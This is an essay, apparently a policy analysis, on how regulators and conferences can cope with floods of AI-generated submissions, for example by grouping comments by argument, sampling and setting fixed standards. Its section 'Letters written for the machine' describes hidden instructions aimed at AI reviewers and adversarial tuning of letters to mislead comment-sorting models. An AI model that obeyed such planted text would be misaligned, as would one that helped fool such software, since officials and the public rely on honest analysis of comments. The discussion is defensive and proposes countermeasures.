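Even a perfect detector would only show how a text was written. Avasthi's post against the arXiv cap begins with a disclosure that Avasthi ranted to Claude, had it organise the complaints into a post, then argued with it and revised the result. A detector might well flag the post, even though the complaints are Avasthi's own.

A detector of AI-written text could likewise flag both a letter that a disabled resident dictated to an AI system and 5,000 letters that a campaign firm generated and sent in people's names without asking them. It would miss a forged letter that a human copywriter wrote.

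Researchers have begun to separate a text's ideas from its wording. Desai and colleagues define ideas as what the author decided to say, such as the claims and their order. In a sample of texts where a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified the ideas as human 99% of the time. A detector that judges ideas rather than wording would be fairer to the resident who dictates. But a resident who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against a rule, and finds one convincing, believes it as sincerely as someone who read it in a newspaper.

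Checking comments with the most capable models also creates a risk for people who need anonymity, because an official who uses a model to check whether AI wrote a complaint can also use it to try to identify the writer. Given only the text of each review, Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It relied on what it had learned in training, and was more accurate for people whose writing it had probably seen more of. A factory worker who has published nothing is therefore fairly safe, but an engineer with a popular blog might not be.

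Detectors make more sense where the rule restricts AI writing. English Wikipedia and the NeurIPS track for position papers want people to do the writing, so a flag there is evidence of a violation. An agency that takes public comments would do better to contact the sender of a flagged comment and read the comment in the meantime. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Advantage it reduces | Whom it may shut out | Evidence so far |
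|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Sending many submissions that are each worth little | Poor people, small news outlets | Australia dropped its plan; US self-represented cases surged despite a $405 fee |
| Refundable deposit | Sending many submissions that officials will judge abusive | People who cannot spare the money for a while | Only the theoretical argument |
| Cap per person | Sending more than a person could write | Productive people who work alone; anonymous senders, if it requires a name | One month at arXiv, too short to judge |
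| Limit on work per request | Long, complicated requests | Investigative researchers, people who deal with disorganised agencies | Australia proposed one but never tried it |
| Appearing in person | Acting without a human present | Disabled people, carers, shift workers, people who live far away | Precedents from before AI agents |
| Time limit on a form | Almost none, since agents are faster | Slow readers, people who use screen readers | None in its favour |
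| AI detector | Passing off generated text as one's own writing | Some non-native writers, people who use AI to edit or dictate | Very accurate on long English texts, much less reliable on short or mixed ones |

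## Weighing arguments instead of counting submissions

Fees, caps and detectors are all meant to keep some submissions out. An institution can instead accept every submission but give repeated arguments no extra weight, so that nobody gains by sending the same one a thousand times. It would then matter much less which letters came from AI agents.

### Twenty thousand letters, four points

Suppose a regulator proposes to phase out gas water heaters and receives 20,000 letters of objection. Officials sort the letters and find four different arguments. Some letters make more than one.

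| Point | Letters that make it | The regulator's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps cost too much to install | 12,400 | Adds a rebate for poorer households |
| Many older homes would need rewiring | 7,900 | Gives those homes two more years |
| The power grid could fail in a heatwave | 4,300 | Cites the grid operator's forecast and changes nothing |
| Heat pumps do not fit the cupboards in mobile homes | 3 | Exempts mobile homes |

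The regulator publishes this list and answers each point once. It separately reports that 6,200 letters came from verified senders, meaning distinct people who confirmed they had sent one.

If an operator then sends 20,000 more versions of the cost argument under invented names, the regulator still has four points to answer and still counts 6,200 verified senders. The three people who wrote about mobile homes get their exemption because their point was good. A whistleblower can stay anonymous and still get an argument listed, since verification affects only the count of senders.

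Someone still has to check the extra letters for a fifth point, which would take 667 hours at two minutes per letter. The new rule removes the reward for sending more letters, but an operator who wants to waste the regulator's time can still do so unless software can do much of the reading.

### When two letters make the same point

Officials need a way to decide which letters make the same point. A reasonable test is whether a single reply would fully answer them all. A reply offering a rebate might answer two residents who cannot afford a heat pump, even if they word their letters differently. It would not answer a landlord whose 40 flats share one gas boiler, although that letter is also about cost.

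Grouping submissions by argument makes repetition worthless but rewards variety. An operator could have an agent write 500 narrow technical objections that each need a separate reply. At two hours per reply, answering them would take 1,000 hours. US agencies only have to answer significant points, but they would have to study all 500 objections to find out which are significant. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, warned that AI could help people write comments that seem to present evidence. An agent can invent a study in seconds, while an official may need an hour to confirm that it doesn't exist. Officials could reduce this work by asking the sender for a copy before searching for the study themselves.

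Officials can abuse the method too. An official who wants to avoid dealing with the landlord's boiler could file the letter under "cost" and point to the rebate. The regulator could guard against this by publishing a draft of the list that shows where it placed each letter, and giving senders two weeks to object. Agents could flood that stage as well, but an official can check an objection to a letter's placement by reading that letter.

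### One copy of each campaign letter

A more modest reform is to publish one copy of a campaign letter on behalf of everyone who sent it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already does this. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report that the EPA's docket for a recent rule on which waters federal law protects shows 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted. They think 47 campaigns, each with a representative record on the docket, account for much of the gap. Readers therefore have far less to get through, but they may never see a personal paragraph that someone added to a campaign letter.

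The Administrative Conference recommended measures of this kind in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It suggested that agencies use software to remove duplicates and encourage organisers to put many signatures on one comment. According to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, agencies were to "welcome" such joint comments and consider other ways of displaying comments online.

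These recommendations came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and AI rewording has since weakened the advice on duplicates. The advice on joint comments still makes sense because one letter with 5,000 signatures, whether written by a person or an AI, spares officials from sorting thousands of separate comments, although somebody has to check the signatures.

Regulations.gov shows what can happen without such a check. Until September 2026, people who attached a file could state how many people or organisations it represented. The form accepted any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments as a sign of public interest in a proposal on federal grants, although that proposal's docket held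 about 164,000.

Until GSA removed the question on 4 September, a person could inflate the total with one attachment and no AI. GSA later reworded the description of the total but did not correct the old totals. One of them, for a maintenance order covering a single aircraft model, shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anybody inflated that number, but they know of no other explanation.

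### H.R. 9643

Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill, H.R. 9643, that would write some of these ideas into US law. As originally written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies post a single copy of a mass comment, or of one variation on it, labeled with the number of submissions it represented. In a 2024 speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, a supporter of an earlier version stressed that agencies would still have to publish that number.

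The committee chair's replacement text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), drops the single-copy option. It has four main requirements:

- Agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment.
- They label comments that belong to a mass campaign, where they can reasonably identify them.
- The White House budget office issues guidance within 240 days, and each agency adopts a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year.
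- GAO reports within two years on how to identify computer-generated comments, how common they are and what effect they have.

The House Oversight Committee voted 24 to 19 on 22 July 2026 to send an amended bill to the full House, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, as Legis1 recorded. The committee probably adopted the chair's text. Its summary before the meeting, *Comer Announces Full Committee Markup to Lower Prescription Drug Prices*, mentioned extra authority to manage similar comments, but its summary afterwards, *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), did not. The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill since.

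The bill would do little to make extra submissions worthless. It states that nothing in it affects how agencies consider mass comments, and it requires a label only for mass comments, not for comments written by software. Its definition of a mass comment includes "substantively identical" texts, which could cover AI rewordings of the same comment, but an agency would first have to recognise them.

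The human check also tests whether a person submitted the comment, not whether the comment is genuine. A disabled resident who dictated every word of her letter could fail because she let an agent press the button, while a campaign worker who pasted in 500 forged letters by hand would pass. The bill doesn't specify what happens to a comment that fails, so each agency would presumably set its own policy on whether to count the resident's letter.

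### Asking a random sample

Even an accurate count of verified senders mainly measures how well a campaign organised its supporters. Officials who want to know what residents think can survey a random sample of them.

A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the sample size), whether they come from a town of 50,000 or from the 17 million residents of the South Coast air district. The 20,000 emails that the district received would not have changed such a result, because sending more messages does not put an operator in the sample.

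An operator could still try to influence the people in the sample, and whoever commissions the survey can slant its questions. Uneven response rates are a more ordinary problem. If residents are evenly split but 20% of opponents and 10% of supporters answer, the survey would show 67% against the rule. Inventing respondents would be harder in surveys by post or in person than in open online ones, though a selected resident could still hand the questions to an AI agent.

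Survey respondents may also never have considered the issue they are asked about. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by giving randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and discuss it. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the members who voted supported allowing it without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two questions differed, so the figures are close partly by luck, but the wider public did not reject the assembly's result.

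Such assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*. With 100 members, the margin of error is about 10 points, so an assembly is better at working out a considered recommendation than at measuring opinion precisely. A lobbyist also gains more from persuading each member. Changing ten minds would move the result by ten points, compared with one point in a survey of 1,000 people.

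Enríquez and colleagues want AI to let far more people deliberate, for example by summarising thousands of contributions and translating between languages. They point to platforms such as Pol.is, which groups participants' opinions as they arrive. But if anyone can join such a platform, an operator can open hundreds of accounts to make a group look larger than it is. Random invitations would prevent this if the invited people took part themselves.

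Sampling suits elected boards better than federal agencies, which usually have to base their decisions on reasons and evidence. It can also miss the people a rule affects most. If one resident in 5,000 lives in a mobile home with a cupboard too small for a heat pump, a random sample of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of including none of these residents. A regulator that replaced open comments with a survey would therefore probably not learn about the problem.

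### A fixed number or a fixed standard for papers

Scientific conferences could make a comparable change by accepting a fixed number of papers, or every paper that meets a fixed standard, instead of a fixed share of submissions. When the share is fixed, fake papers with no chance of acceptance create extra places for real ones.

Suppose 10,000 human papers would normally produce 2,500 acceptances under all three rules. The table shows what happens when an operator adds 1,000 fakes.

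| Rule | If all the fakes are hopeless | If the fakes are as good as the average paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 25% of submissions | 2,750 human papers | 2,500 human papers and 250 fakes |
| Accept 2,500 papers | 2,500 human papers | About 2,270 human papers and 230 fakes |
| Accept every paper that meets the standard | 2,500 human papers | 2,500 human papers and 250 fakes |

If a conference accepts either a fixed number of papers or every paper that meets a fixed standard, nobody gains by submitting hopeless fakes. Once AI can write respectable papers, however, a fixed number makes human authors lose places to the fakes. A fixed standard avoids this, but the conference has to find room for every paper that qualifies.

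Accepting a fixed number of papers would not stop authors from submitting more, since grant applications have surged even though funders' budgets are fixed. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* comes close to a fixed standard by asking reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested, without requiring the paper to beat its competitors.

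Under a fixed standard, an operator could still submit many fakes and hope that reviewers accept some by mistake. The standard may also drift if reviewers see more weak papers. Organisers could measure the drift by mixing in a few papers from earlier years and comparing their new scores with the original ones, although reviewers might recognise papers that have since been published. Reviewers still have to assess the fakes under either rule.

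### Software that reads the comments

Some US agencies already use AI to analyze public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the CDC, the national public-health agency, uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. HHS, the federal health department, explains in its entry on the CDC tool, *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, that reading comments by hand takes analysts a lot of time and effort.

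Sorting submissions by stance does little to help weigh arguments. If a broker supports a rule but warns that banks take 45 days to supply the required figures, the software records one more supporter and omits the warning. Sorting by stance also produces totals that an operator can inflate.

Sorting by topic is closer to what the four-point list requires. A second CDC tool does this, and staff still review every comment by hand afterward, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*. Another HHS agency used a language model to draft summaries and tag comments by topic, sentiment and intent (such as a question or suggestion). HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* says that policy experts chose most of the topics and lists the tool as retired. Choosing topics in advance is convenient, but comments about a problem nobody foresaw won't have a matching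 label.

There seem to be no published error rates for any of these tools. Even an overall accuracy figure would reveal little about whether a tool catches rare arguments. Suppose software classified all 20,000 letters about water heaters correctly except the three about mobile homes, which it filed under "cost". It would be 99.985% accurate but would miss one of the four points.

A random check would probably not reveal the mistake either. If officials reread 300 of the letters, they would have less than a 5% chance of picking any of the three. They could learn more by writing 50 test letters, each with a point that appears nowhere else, and mixing them in before the software starts. If the software found only 45 of those points, officials would know it could easily miss a rare one. They could then read every letter the software had trouble classifying, which would probably take much less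 time than reading all 20,000.

### What an agency would have to explain

US courts expect agencies to engage in reasoned decision-making, meaning that a rule must be reasonable and reasonably explained. Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made with AI. One difficulty is that people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says an agency might have to explain why and how developers built and tuned an AI tool, what prompts officials gave it, and how staff checked its answers. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but proposes safeguards because agencies already use it. The memo also describes a lawsuit that a student advocacy group filed in October 2025 to make the administration disclose how much it uses AI in rulemaking. The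 group believes the Education Department used AI to review and answer comments.

The difficulty of seeing inside a model may matter less than the former officials fear if the model only sorts the letters. A court can compare the list of points with the letters themselves, as it could if a junior clerk had done the sorting. An agency that missed a significant comment would be in trouble whether a person or a model missed it. The model's reasoning matters more if officials let it decide which objections deserve a change to the rule.

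Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could help agencies process comments and help courts and the public search the record for weak assumptions. A recent revision of one air-quality limit took three years, during which the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Under the proposal, agencies using AI would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and judges would give more deference to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. This would give agencies a good reason to run tests like the one with 50 planted letters, but people would first have to agree on what an adequate audit of comment-reading software involves.

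The case against using AI is stronger when it writes the replies. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines an agency that uses AI to answer every comment in detail. The agency would look unusually attentive, but its staff might not have thought about even the best comments. Officials may discover that their defence is weak when they have to write it out, but probably not when they tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". Aida concedes that human officials also become attached to their proposals, so the difference is one of degree.

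Grouping letters by argument makes this danger easier to avoid. Once software has reduced 20,000 letters to four points, officials have only four replies to write, so AI drafting would save them little time.

### Letters written for the machine

If software reads the letters, senders have a reason to write for the software. Authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers, and somebody could do the same in a file attached to a public comment. Agencies can remove invisible text before the software sees it. They would find it harder to stop an operator from wording an ordinary cost complaint so that a model mistakes it for a new point, for example by presenting it as a separate legal issue. Neither trick seems to have been documented in public comments, but few agencies have used such software for long.

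An operator who knew which model and prompt an agency used could privately test thousands of versions of a letter and send the ones that worked. This is a reason against the disclosure that Skerry and Aida both want. An agency could avoid much of the problem by publishing the model and prompt after the comment period closes, when outsiders could still check the sorting but nobody could send another letter. It could also run a second model from a different developer and have people read the letters that the two models sorted differently.

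Skerry also worries that analysis will deteriorate as agencies feed AI-written comments into their models. The term for this, "model collapse", usually refers to what happens when developers train models on the output of other models. An agency that uses a finished model to sort comments isn't training it, so the concern seems misplaced here. But thousands of similar AI letters could still make an unusual human one harder to notice.

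### Experiences that a summary leaves out

Grouping submissions can also erase people's experience even when nobody is attacking the process. Suppose a resident on a home ventilator writes that a power cut is more dangerous for her than for her neighbours. A model might file her letter under "grid reliability", where the reply cites a forecast of two short outages a year. That may reassure most households, but it does not address the danger to her. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints, partly because the models' training data do too.

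The test of whether a single reply would suffice would put her letter in a separate group, if whoever applied it understood what an outage means for someone on a ventilator. Officials could make her point less likely to be missed by reading the smallest groups in full and quoting individual letters in the published list. Human readers may also miss it if they are tired or have never met anyone in her position, so software with these checks should be compared with the hurried reading that large dockets get now.

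### Strength of feeling and the wish to be heard

Other critics argue that the number of comments does matter. The Center for Progressive Reform accepts that rulemaking is not a popular vote, but argues that people's views and preferences are often relevant to an agency's decision. The law lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments. When agencies were discussing the 2021 recommendations, a coalition of advocacy groups objected that a draft might still treat genuine mass comments as a disruption. In Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, they stressed that such participation is important for communities of colour, which harmful policy changes affect disproportionately.

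Strength of feeling is information. If 55% of residents mildly favour a rule and 45% expect it to ruin them, an official should want to know. A large number of letters is much weaker evidence of strong feeling now than when each one took effort to write. A survey can ask how strongly people feel and what they stand to lose, though respondents lose nothing by exaggerating. For groups that surveys reach badly, officials may learn more by going to their meetings than by waiting for letters or survey answers.

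People may also stop writing if they think nobody reads their letters. A list of four points could discourage them too, since the 12,401st complaint about the cost wouldn't change the list. But the regulator could send each person a short message showing where it had recorded their letter and how it had replied. Most people who send a campaign letter today don't get a message like this.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such messages would keep people involved. A regulator could test this cheaply by sending the messages to a random half of its verified senders and comparing how many people in each half comment on its next proposal.
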